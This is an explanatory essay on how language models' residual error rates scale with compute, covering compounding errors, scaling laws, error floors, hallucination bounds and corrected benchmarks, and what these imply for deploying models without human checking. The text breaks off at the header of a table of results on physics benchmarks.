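# How language models' residual error rates scale with compute, and what that implies for deployment without human checking

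## What residual errors are and why the last few per cent matter

A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. People now use these models to answer questions, write software and do office work. Developers improve them largely by using more computation ("compute"). The models already succeed most of the time on much routine work, but how often they still fail is an open question. If the remaining errors keep shrinking as compute grows, at some point nobody will need to read each output before it takes effect, but people will have to keep checking if the errors level off first.

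The residual error rate is the share of attempts that still fail once a system does a task well on average. Engineers often measure it in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the error rate, so 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. A success probability p is worth −log10(1 − p) nines, which can be a fraction. The textbook section *Nines of Reliability* compares two improvements of one percentage point. Going from 62% to 63% adds 0.012 of a nine, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.301, about 25 times as much, because it halves the number of failures.

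Suppose a model books 1,000 invoices a day. At 90% accuracy it gets 100 wrong, and at 99% it gets ten wrong. A clerk who doesn't know which ten are wrong still has to look at all 1,000, so the higher accuracy leaves far fewer errors to correct but almost as much checking to do. The office can stop checking only when it can accept the errors that nobody would catch.

How much a residual error rate matters depends on the number of requests and the harm each error does. In *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running online services, a service with 2.5 million requests a day and a target of 99.99% can fail 250 times a day and still meet its target. The chapter also contrasts a contacts app that fails to load some profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger, which is worse even if the number of errors is the same. Errors in aircraft and reactors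 can do far more harm. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that a 5% error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, while critical subsystems need failure rates below one in a billion, which is more than 50 million times lower. The committee thought it essentially impossible to close that gap by statistical learning alone.

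Unsupervised deployment means use in which a model's outputs take effect without a person reviewing each one. It is unrelated to "unsupervised learning", a training method. The car industry's levels of automation, which the National Academies also describe, are a helpful comparison. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes but the driver must watch throughout. At Level 4, nobody needs to intervene, though only within a defined domain, such as dry freeways in daylight. Most proposals to let a language model work unchecked resemble Level 4 because they cover one kind of task, within limits. People may still provide support remotely. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, said in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that driverless cars have more remote staff behind them than a passenger might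 expect, though he added that he did not know the details.

### How errors compound

If a task has n steps that must all be right, and each independently succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. A 1,000-step task therefore succeeds 36.8% of the time at 99.9% per step, and about 90% of the time at 99.99%. In Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior*, Nathan Lambert compares this to chip manufacturing, where small losses at each of hundreds or thousands of steps reduce the final yield.

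*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that a model can take ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its chance of having made no errors falls to s, where p is its accuracy per step. Each extra nine of accuracy, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, therefore lets the model complete a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success, even when its accuracy on single steps rises by less than one percentage point.

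| Success per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% | Steps until it falls to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | under 0.01% | practically 0 | 7 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | under 0.01% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 6,931 | 100 |

The last column is the relevant one for work that nobody checks. A system that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps without an error, but it can take only ten steps if the whole task has to come out right 99 times in 100.

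All of this depends on two simplifying assumptions, which Sinha and colleagues state explicitly: each step has the same chance of success whatever happened at the others, and the model never corrects a mistake.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that steps fail independently. If the average accuracy stays at 99.9% but failures can cluster or spread in any pattern, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error can be anything from 0% (every run contains exactly one bad step) to 99.9% (one run in a thousand fails at every step). Real models' errors are not always independent. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals the record contained, the more often the models made mistakes later. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

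Models can correct some of their own errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment that inserted errors into models' worked solutions to mathematics problems. Every model recovered from some of these errors, but all except DeepSeek's R1 did noticeably worse than they did without them. If a model with an error rate of 0.1% per step corrected nine in ten of its errors, its effective error rate would be 0.01% per step.

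Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) object to the formula more broadly in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They argue that only about 5% to 10% of the tokens (word fragments) in a text are real decision points and that the rest carry almost no risk of error, so long outputs should be correct much more often than p^n predicts. They draw on other people's results and report no new measurements. Concentrating the errors in fewer steps does not help much by itself. If all the risk in the 1,000-step example fell on 90 key steps, each failing 1.1% of the time, the task would still succeed only 36.6% of the time. Long tasks benefit if the number of key steps grows more slowly than the length of the task. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that it does, which only measurements of success at different task lengths can test.

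### Random and systematic errors

Two models can both score 90% on a test but make different kinds of errors. One might have a 10% chance of failing each question, while the other always fails the same tenth of the questions and gets the rest right. A single run of the test isn't enough to distinguish them, but repeating it shows whether the errors fall on the same questions each time.

The unsteady model makes random errors, which another attempt would often avoid. With a second attempt, and a perfect checker to pick out a correct answer if there is one, its error rate falls from 10% to 1%. A third attempt lowers it to 0.1%. Even without a checker, a majority vote over three attempts leaves at most 2.8% of answers wrong, and a vote over five leaves at most 0.9%. The blind-spot model's error rate stays at 10% regardless of the number of attempts. Its errors are systematic, meaning that they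 recur on most attempts at the same input.

If someone can describe the tenth of invoices that the blind-spot model gets wrong (those in a foreign currency, say), the office can send those to a person and let the rest through without errors. It can't do this with the unsteady model, because nothing about an invoice shows in advance that the model will fail on it. A blind spot that nobody has noticed is dangerous, though, because the model then gets every foreign-currency invoice wrong all year, and a second copy of the model, used as a checker, approves them.

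Real models make both sorts of error. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate them by asking a model the same question at least 30 times. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of single answers around that average. In theory, averaging E answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. They found this pattern when they averaged up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini on a set of hard science questions.

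They also compared models of different sizes from the Qwen3 family. Larger models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, however, the scatter shrank faster than the bias, so a larger share of the remaining error was systematic. On the hardest questions the systematic share fell, though the results were noisy. People would most like to use simple retries on tasks they might leave unchecked, and the model finds most of those tasks easy, so the result is a reason to expect less from retries there. However, it comes from one family of fairly small models.

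A reader commenting on Lambert's essay in Interconnects suggested that the remedy for an error depends on its cause. A 1% error rate might come from bad luck in sampling, from some steps being harder than others, or from one missing ability that causes repeated failures. The reader guessed that more compute of any kind would reduce errors from bad luck, while harder steps would need more training. A little targeted training might fix a missing ability, or the problem might persist through any amount of scaling. Lambert replied that the arithmetic doesn't distinguish between the three causes and that separating them would probably require looking inside the model.

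### Three candidate curves

Developers can spend compute in three ways. Training compute is used to make the model. Inference compute is used each time the model runs, for example on longer reasoning or more attempts. Verification compute runs a verifier, which is a program or another model that accepts or rejects outputs. A person can do the same job at a different cost. If e is the residual error rate and C is the amount of one kind of compute, we can plot e against C on logarithmic axes, where each gridline marks a factor of ten.

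If the error rate e follows a **power law towards zero**, e = aC^(−b), where C is compute, its graph on log-log axes is a straight line that slopes down for ever. The constant a sets the line's height and the exponent b its steepness. Cutting e tenfold, which adds one nine of reliability, takes 10^(1/b) times the compute. That is 10 times if b = 1, 100 times if b = 0.5, and about 2,150 times if b = 0.3. With b = 0.3, adding two nines takes about 4.6 million times the compute. That value is plausible, since *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports an exponent of 0.299 for speech recognition, though with the amount of training data, not compute, on the horizontal axis.

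With **a power law down to a floor**, e = e0 + aC^(−b), the line starts out like the pure power law's, then bends and runs flat at e0. This is the error floor, an error rate above zero that more compute of the given kind does not reduce. Suppose the floor is 0.5% and the model now fails 10% of the time. Reaching 1% takes 19 times the compute if b = 1, compared with 10 times under the pure power law, and about 18,300 times if b = 0.3. No amount of compute reaches 0.1%, because that is below the floor. The 2017 paper sketches this shape and names two likely causes, unpredictability in the data itself and mislabelled examples, but it reports the flat stretch only in toy problems.

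In a mixture model, the error rate is e = s + (1 − s)q^n, where the language model always fails on a share s of inputs, fails on the others with probability q per attempt, and makes n attempts from which a perfect checker chooses. Inference compute is proportional to n. If s is 1% and q is one in eleven, the error rate is 10% with one attempt, 1.8% with two, 1.07% with three and 1.01% with four. On the plot, the curve drops steeply and then flattens just above 1%. Tripling the compute cuts the error rate nearly tenfold, but further attempts barely reduce it. Repeated attempts can't bring the error rate below s, though better training might reduce s itself.

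It is hard to tell from ordinary test scores whether a model's error rate follows a pure power law or one with a floor at, say, 0.1%. Where the first curve gives an error rate of 10%, the second gives 10.1%, and a test would need about 90,000 questions to bring its standard error down to that difference. The curves separate clearly only near the floor, where the first gives 0.1% and the second gives 0.2%. So a model with a 10% error rate can be on what looks like a straight line on a log-log plot and still be heading for a floor at 0.1%.

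### The march of nines

In the interview with Patel, Karpathy called progress in self-driving "a march of nines" and said, "Every single nine is the same amount of work." A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He thought his team at Tesla had added two or three more in about five years, but he wasn't sure of the number. This rule of thumb is a practitioner's recollection from one field, not a measurement, and "work" here includes both computation and engineers finding and patching failures.

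Taken literally, the claim that every nine takes the same amount of work is more optimistic than any of the three curves for large-scale training. On a pure power law, each nine takes 10^(1/b) times as much compute as the one before. Both can hold if compute grows exponentially. If it grows fourfold a year, to pick a round figure, every nine takes 1.7 years at b = 1 and 5.5 years at b = 0.3, so each feels like the same amount of work to the people doing it. The claim also implies that the error rate has no floor. Google's handbook is more pessimistic and warns that one step up in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the previous step. On a power law that would correspond to b = 0.5, but the handbook is about servers and gives no data for the figure either.

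Patel questioned whether the experience carries over to language models. He suggested that much of the decade in self-driving was spent on basic perception and common sense, which language models now have from the start. Karpathy doubted how much of that work they really save. He thought software might be harder in some ways, because it is a much broader domain than driving and one bad mistake can do almost unlimited damage. Patel added that human drivers, by his estimate, make a mistake about once every seven years, but a coding agent (a model that writes and runs software by itself) produces so much code that it would reach the equivalent of those seven years far sooner.

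Karpathy was also pessimistic about agents in that interview, but he soon changed his mind. By February 2026, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He was judging whether agents are useful at all and gave no failure rate, so we can't use his judgement to estimate how much effort the later nines will take.

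## What scaling laws and learning theory predict about an error floor

The best-known formula with a floor describes how well a model predicts text. During training, a language model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the losses of many models with

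L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, so the loss approaches E. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even for an ideal model.

This constant isn't a floor on task errors. Suppose there are ten equally common ways to phrase the correct answer to a question. An ideal model can't predict which one a writer will choose, so its loss on that answer is log2(10), or about 3.3 bits. But it never gets the question wrong, because all ten phrasings are correct. An ideal model also matches how often people make mistakes, so if 10% of writers give the wrong date for a battle, it puts 10% of its probability on the wrong date. It errs one time in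 ten if it samples from its predictions, but never if it always gives its most likely answer.

A loss close to E doesn't guarantee few errors either. If one token in a million completes a multiplication, and the model gets every one of them wrong with an extra loss of 10 bits each, its average loss rises by only 0.00001 bits. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the loss on about ten million tokens for Pythia, an open family of language models. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but they contributed little to the average, which came mostly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits. The average loss is therefore a poor guide to performance on the things a model nearly always gets right, which are the ones that matter for a residual error rate.

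The value of E is also uncertain, because it is an extrapolation to infinite compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts the losses of larger models poorly, and that it gets worse as the gap in compute grows. Including a constant such as E also changes the fitted exponent. Michaud and colleagues fitted a power law without a constant to the Pythia models and got an exponent of 0.083 for parameters, which means that cutting the loss tenfold takes about a trillion times as many parameters. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, quotes a corrected exponent of 0.348 for the formula that includes E, which means that cutting the parameter term tenfold takes about 750 times as many. The two fits use different data, so the constant may not account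 for the whole difference between the exponents.

### From compute to task accuracy

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, linked loss to task errors. They trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and averaged the error rate over 17 tasks. The average followed

Err = ε − k·exp(−γL),

where L is the loss and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. Using runs with a twentieth of the compute, they predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within one percentage point.

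Since the loss can't fall below E, the predicted error can't fall below ε − k·exp(−γE). This limit is an assumption carried over from the loss law. With some values of the constants it would be negative, which is impossible for an error rate. The data also provide little evidence about low error rates, because the tasks include puzzles from the BIG-bench collection, and models of this size almost certainly failed well over a tenth of the questions on average.

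Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave out the loss and fit accuracy directly to training compute C:

−log Q = A/C^α.

Q is accuracy, corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. When errors are rare, −log Q is almost equal to the error rate 1 − Q, so the formula is approximately a pure power law in which the error rate falls towards zero. The researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the formula to the runs that used less compute. Its accuracy predictions for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute were off by an average of two percentage points over 12 tests.

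The formula assumes an accuracy ceiling of 100% because, Krajewski and colleagues argue, perfect accuracy on a test is possible in theory, even though text is inherently unpredictable. In an appendix, they add a constant to the formula so that they can estimate the ceiling from the data. The ceiling stayed at 100% on seven of the 12 tests. On PIQA (physical common sense), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and LAMBADA (guessing a passage's last word), it was 90.3%, 91.2% and 94.7%, and the predictions for larger models improved.

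However, better predictions don't prove that a ceiling is real. On WebQS, a set of factual questions, a fitted ceiling of 51% cut the relative prediction error from 7.3% to 1.3%. Krajewski and colleagues think that ceiling is unlikely to be correct, because the models in the fit were still far from a perfect score. Judging from the reported errors, even the larger models answered only about 23% of the questions correctly. The three more plausible ceilings are also extrapolations, since the larger models scored about 80% on PIQA and HellaSwag and 75% on LAMBADA. Those ceilings might also reflect errors in the answer keys. The highest scores were roughly 93% to 95%, on a science test called SciQ, so the data extend only slightly past 90% accuracy.

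If the pure power law did continue, each extra nine of accuracy would take about 200,000 times the compute on ARC-Easy (school science questions) and 7,000 times on SciQ. These multiples follow from the separate exponents that Krajewski and colleagues fitted for parameters and training tokens. When parameters and tokens grow in step, the exponent for compute is half the common value of those two exponents, or about 0.19 for ARC-Easy and 0.26 for SciQ. A developer with a realistic budget could hardly distinguish the ARC-Easy trend from a floor.

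Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used scores from about 7,000 versions of models that other people had trained in many different ways. At each level of training compute, they estimated the accuracy that only the top 2% of models exceed, and they called this the attainable accuracy. They fitted it with an S-shaped curve,

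q = y0 + H·σ(a + b·log C), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The fitted curve levels off at y0 + H, which can be any value up to 100%. With 10^24 arithmetic operations of training compute, attainable accuracy ranged from 42% on GPQA (hard science questions) to 83% on IFEval (following instructions).

Zhang and colleagues assumed that the curve levels off and estimated the height from the data. They compared it with a more flexible curve, which did no better on newer models. Both curves level off by construction, so the comparison doesn't test whether there is a ceiling below 100%. An S-curve doesn't imply an error floor. If its ceiling is 100%, the error rate falls towards zero as a power law in compute, because 1 − σ(t) is close to e^(−t) for large t, and t grows with the logarithm of compute.

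Their comparison across time is more informative. On four of six tests, the curve for older models still fitted newer ones, but on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics test, the attainable accuracy kept rising. In a related fit by model size and release date, it rose from 3% in 2022 to 94% in 2026 for models with 13 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a test that depends more on knowledge, it rose only from 15% to 52%. A ceiling estimated from the early mathematics scores would have reflected the limits of that period's training methods rather than a limit on what models of that size could do.

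A single formula may not describe how accuracy changes with scale on every task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some tasks improve steadily with scale while others plateau or get worse. A neural network trained to extrapolate accuracy curves was off by an average of 2.0 percentage points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for a logistic formula. An average error of two points is still too large to show whether accuracy levels off near 99%.

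### Rare skills and a power law without a floor

The fitted curves can't show whether there is an error floor, but the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues gives a theoretical reason to expect none. In this account, a language model learns many separate skills and facts, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. It learns the most frequently useful ones first.

Suppose each prediction needs one skill, and the kth most common skill is needed with probability proportional to k^(−(α+1)). A model that has learned the first n skills will then lack the one it needs with probability roughly proportional to n^(−α). Michaud and colleagues derive this for the loss, but the same formula gives the error rate if the model always succeeds when it has the needed skill and always fails when it doesn't. The error rate has no floor, because there is always a rarer skill to learn and each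 one removes a few more errors.

If every skill uses the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size. If learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples, n grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), so the error rate falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). At α = 0.4, cutting the error rate to a tenth takes about 320 times as many parameters and 3,200 times as much data.

In a toy experiment with that value of α, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks mastered each puzzle abruptly, but the average loss over all the puzzles fell smoothly, as the theory predicts. The evidence from language models is weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest this is because most tokens depend on many skills at once. That may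 be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how fast the loss falls with more parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with more training steps.

The lack of a floor also depends on a supply of new text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to training on the same text several times, and points out that repetition doesn't create new rare skills. A developer who has run out of text can keep adding compute, but under this theory the error rate will settle at a floor that depends on which skills were common enough in the text to learn. Imperfect learning could create a second floor. If a model still fails 0.1% of the time at skills it has acquired, learning more skills won't remove those failures.

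### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the errors a base model makes on arbitrary facts. A base model has been trained only to predict text and has not yet had the further training that turns it into an assistant. The paper shows that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them, because a generator can be used as a recogniser.

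Take a set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and M are errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. The recogniser's test is half statements from the training text and half errors picked at random. It accepts a statement if the base model gives it a probability above 1/M. The recogniser can go wrong in two ways, and each implies that the generator makes errors too:

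1. It may accept an error. The model gives every such error a probability above 1/M, so the share of errors that the recogniser accepts is smaller than the probability that the model generates one of them.
2. It may reject a valid statement, because the model gives it a probability of 1/M or less. All such statements together make up at most V/M of the model's output. If they make up more than that of the training text, and the model produces low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the text, then errors must fill the gap in its output.

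Adding the two gives

generator's error rate ≥ 2 × recogniser's error rate − V/M − δ.

The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between how often statements above the 1/M threshold occur in the model's output and in the training text. Ordinary training keeps δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling the probabilities of those statements would reduce the loss.

Birthdays are arbitrary facts, because no pattern links a person to a date. If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, the model has a one in 365 chance of guessing it correctly. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often such people will come up by using a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the chance that the next item is new is about equal to the share of items so far that appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears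 only once, then about 20% of future requests will be about people whose birthday doesn't appear at all. A base model that answers every request will get about 20% of birthdays wrong. It can still be right about the people who appeared once, since it may have memorised their birthdays.

The full theorem subtracts some corrections. With N training examples and at least M wrong answers to each question, the error rate is, with 99% probability, at least

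s − 2/M − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share that appeared once. For birthdays M is 364. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the bound is about 19% with a billion examples but only 7.7% with a million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is barely above s, so the bound can't be much higher. An earlier paper by two of the same researchers, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), had a similar result but left out questions and answers of "I don't know".

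The bound does not include model size or training compute. For a calibrated base model trained on a fixed body of text, s is therefore close to a true error floor with respect to compute. Adding more text lowers this floor. If facts have the power-law frequencies of the quantization model, the share of unseen facts falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), the same rate at which that model's error rate falls with data.

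A model can avoid the bound by abstaining. Suppose it gives the right date for the 80% of requests it has data on and answers "I don't know" to the rest. It makes no errors, because the theorem counts "I don't know" as valid, though someone else then has to find the other 20% of the dates. But the training text gives a date every time and the model does so only 80% of the time, so δ is 20 percentage points and the bound falls to zero. Training on text alone discourages abstaining, because the model would predict the text less well. Later training can teach a model to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues argue that these errors are inevitable only for base models. They think assistants still guess because most tests reward guessing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

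The argument about arbitrary facts doesn't apply where a model can learn a rule. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. V3's error was systematic, but R1 avoided it without needing any new facts.

Some impossibility theorems are harsher, but they concern worst cases. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some collections of possible languages, an adversary can choose the true language and the order of the examples so that a given algorithm never produces a correct string. Real tasks don't come from such an adversary, so we can't use the theorem to estimate how often a deployed model will fail.

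### Information missing from the input

Some errors persist because the input doesn't contain what the model needs. Majumdar defines a reliability ceiling for a task,

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the target output before anyone sees the input X, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes. If R* is 1, the input settles the output completely. Processing an input can lose information about the answer but can't create any, so no model can exceed R* on Majumdar's measure, whatever its size.

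We can't convert R* into an error rate without knowing more about the task. If the answer to a yes/no question is "yes" 99% of the time and the input gives no information about which answer is right, R* is zero, but a model that always answers "yes" is wrong only 1% of the time. If "yes" and "no" are equally common and the input indicates the right answer 99% of the time, the lowest possible error rate is again 1%, but R* is 0.92. R* is also below 1 when people choose at random among ten acceptable summaries of a document, even though a model could give an acceptable summary every time. Majumdar handles this for code by treating all programs that pass the same tests as the same answer.

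The theory is more useful for explaining why the ceiling is below 1. If an invoice doesn't show which department ordered the goods, more training or longer reasoning won't reliably recover that information, so the model has an error floor that no kind of compute can remove. Giving the model the list of orders would remove it, so Majumdar calls this a resolvable gap. If the right output depends on a reader's taste, as with a poem, the gap is subjective and no extra information closes it. Formal proofs and fully specified programs have neither gap, so under this theory a model could get them right every time.

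To support the theory, Majumdar compares the best scores on various tests. The leading models bunch together near 100% on several mathematics tests, but well below the maximum on most writing tests. This fits the theory, but models could also bunch together because they share training data and blind spots, or because markers rarely give full marks for writing.

Majumdar's further result about long outputs is wrong as printed. Majumdar assumes that the error rate at each step is at most ε and concludes that an output of n steps fails with probability at least 1 − e^(−εn). This doesn't follow, because a model that never errs satisfies the assumption and never fails. The conclusion would hold if the error rate at each step were at least ε and the model never repaired a mistake, but that result is close to the compounding formula and has the same limitations.

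### Key tokens and bounded domains

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, extend the argument that only 5% to 10% of tokens carry much risk. If k of the n tokens in an output are key tokens, then

P(correct) = (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

where e_key and e_non are the error rates on key tokens and on the rest. The second factor can still matter. In an output of 10,000 tokens, an error rate of one in 100,000 on the ordinary tokens is enough to spoil about 9% of outputs.

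They also claim that errors on key tokens fall into a small number of recurring kinds. One study they cite sorts the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories. In another, two error types account for 86% of failures on HumanEval, a programming test. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the types, AssertionError, usually means only that a program gave the wrong result on a test. Failures with that label can have many different causes, each of which might need its own fix.

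Arbuzov and colleagues conclude that no finite list of fixes can guarantee reliability across all possible tasks. Their proof assumes that new kinds of failure keep appearing that earlier fixes don't cover, which is almost the same as assuming the conclusion. They also acknowledge that the result concerns the worst case. If the most common kind of failure accounts for half of all errors, the next for a quarter, and so on without end, no finite list of fixes covers every kind, but fixing the ten most common removes 99.9% of the errors. The result therefore doesn't show that a general-purpose model has an error floor.

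They are more optimistic about bounded domains, such as reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction with fixed tools and a fixed quality standard. If such a domain has K kinds of failure, they estimate that lowering the error rate on hard decisions from e to ε takes about K^(1−ε/e) fixes. With 17 kinds of failure and an error rate of 10%, the first five fixes lower the rate to 4.3%. Reaching 1% takes 13 fixes, and reaching 0.1% requires finding and fixing all 17 kinds of failure. Errors also compound across decisions, so a task with 20 hard decisions, each with a 1% error rate, still fails 18% of the time.

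The rare kinds of failure are also the hardest to find. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that the number of known kinds grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. At their estimated growth rate, finding five more kinds takes about 15 times as many observed failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many. They call this logarithmic growth a postulate and note that nobody has published the measurements that would test it. They also assume that the number of kinds in a bounded domain is finite or effectively capped.

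The best evidence for their approach comes from fixes that remove one kind of error completely. Constrained decoding prevents a model from choosing any token that would break a required format, so it eliminates format errors regardless of the model's size. In another example they cite, letting a model run Python code for its calculations raised its score on a set of arithmetic problems from 20.1% to 61.5%. The remaining errors came from misunderstanding the problem, which running code doesn't fix.

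Any such list is valid only while the domain stays the same. New document formats, users or reference material can cause kinds of failure that the old fixes don't cover, even if the model hasn't changed.

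## Tests on simple questions with corrected answer keys

Rare failures must be found before they can be fixed, and ordinary benchmarks are bad at finding them because some of the answers in their answer keys are wrong (label noise). If 5% of the answers are wrong, a model that really fails 1% of the time scores about 94%, and one that fails 0.1% of the time scores about 95%. The second model makes a tenth as many errors, but its score is less than one percentage point higher.

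Developers also tend to abandon a benchmark just when the last few per cent of errors become worth studying. According to Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, a new test usually starts out hard, scores climb and then stall at around 90% to 95%, people attribute the remaining errors to the answer key, and the field moves on to a harder test. Vals AI stopped adding new models to *MATH 500* (2026), its leaderboard for mathematics problems, when the top three scored between 96.0% and 96.4%. Nobody can tell from those scores whether the last 4% are the models' mistakes or mistakes in the test.

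Label noise can also distort comparisons between models. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) covers a test in which systems identify the meaning of a word in a given sentence. Once systems score above 90%, label noise largely determines their ranking. Successive corrections to the labels raised the scores of leading language models by ten points.

### Fifteen cleaned benchmarks

Vendrow and colleagues wanted to know what errors remained once faulty questions were corrected or removed. They took questions from fifteen older benchmarks, gave them to several leading models, and read every question that at least one model had missed. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One problem in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, contradicts itself by mentioning ten stalls of cows at the start and twenty at the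 end. The key for a problem in SVAMP gives 2 as the number of bags of cookies, although the problem includes the words "You had 14 bags".

This method misses any bad question on which all the models agreed with the key, so the counts of bad questions are lower bounds. The last column of the table shows how OpenAI's o1, the best model tested, did on the cleaned questions.

| Benchmark | Questions examined | Removed as bad | Answers corrected | Share of models' apparent errors due to the benchmark | o1's errors after cleaning |
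|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp (one-step arithmetic) | 159 | 9 | 0 | 90% | 0 of 150 |
| SingleEq (one-equation problems) | 109 | 9 | 0 | 93% | 0 of 100 |
| MultiArith (several-step arithmetic) | 174 | 3 | 3 | 89% | 0 of 171 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% | 0 of 273 |
| GSM8K (harder word problems) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% | 2 of 274 |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% | 1 of 268 |
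| Logical Deduction | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 of 200 |
| Object Counting | 200 | 9 | 0 | 24% | 0 of 191 |
| Navigate (following directions) | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 of 200 |
| TabFact (reading tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 | 75% | 0 of 173 |
| HotpotQA (reading) | 250 | 66 | 6 | 91% | 0 of 184 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 250 | 86 | 4 | 82% | 5 of 164 |
| DROP (reading) | 250 | 41 | 6 | 77% | 0 of 209 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10% | 5 of 195 |
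| VQA v2.0 (questions about pictures) | 600 | 352 | all relabelled | not measured | 10 of 248 |

The figure for VQA v2.0 overstates the number of bad questions, because the dataset's pictures come in pairs and the researchers dropped both if either was ambiguous.

On eight of the benchmarks, flaws in the benchmark caused at least three-quarters of the apparent errors. On Winograd, however, cleaning reduced the average number of errors per model only from 16.6 to 15.0. After cleaning, all 24 models still missed at least one question on each of GSM8K, SQuAD2.0 and Winograd.

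One of the Winograd questions is about someone who couldn't find a spoon, stirred coffee with a pen and regretted doing so "because it got full of ink". Most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, answered that "it" referred to the pen.

Some failures were systematic. Three models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Small) had trouble with questions about which of two events happened second. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly worked out that a Russian blockade came before a treaty, then gave the blockade as its answer. Vendrow and colleagues generated more questions of this form, and each of the three models got over 85% of them wrong, while some other models had no difficulty. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a different error, less consistently. When a division came out as a whole number of buses, it sometimes added one more, and it did so 20%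 of the time when the right answer was a prime number.

More capable models made fewer errors. Averaged over the five kinds of text question, the error rate was 0.75% for o1 and 11.1% for Mistral Small. It was 1.9% for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and 4.0% for the 70-billion version. The cleaned sets are too small to follow this trend much further, since a model that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 100 questions.

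### Newer models on corrected physics tests

All those models date from January 2025 or earlier. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach with much newer models and harder questions. Physicists reviewed six benchmarks in their own subfields. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, averaged over four attempts at each question (five for the original CritPt score).

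| Benchmark | Questions kept | Original score | Corrected score | Questions never answered correctly in four attempts |
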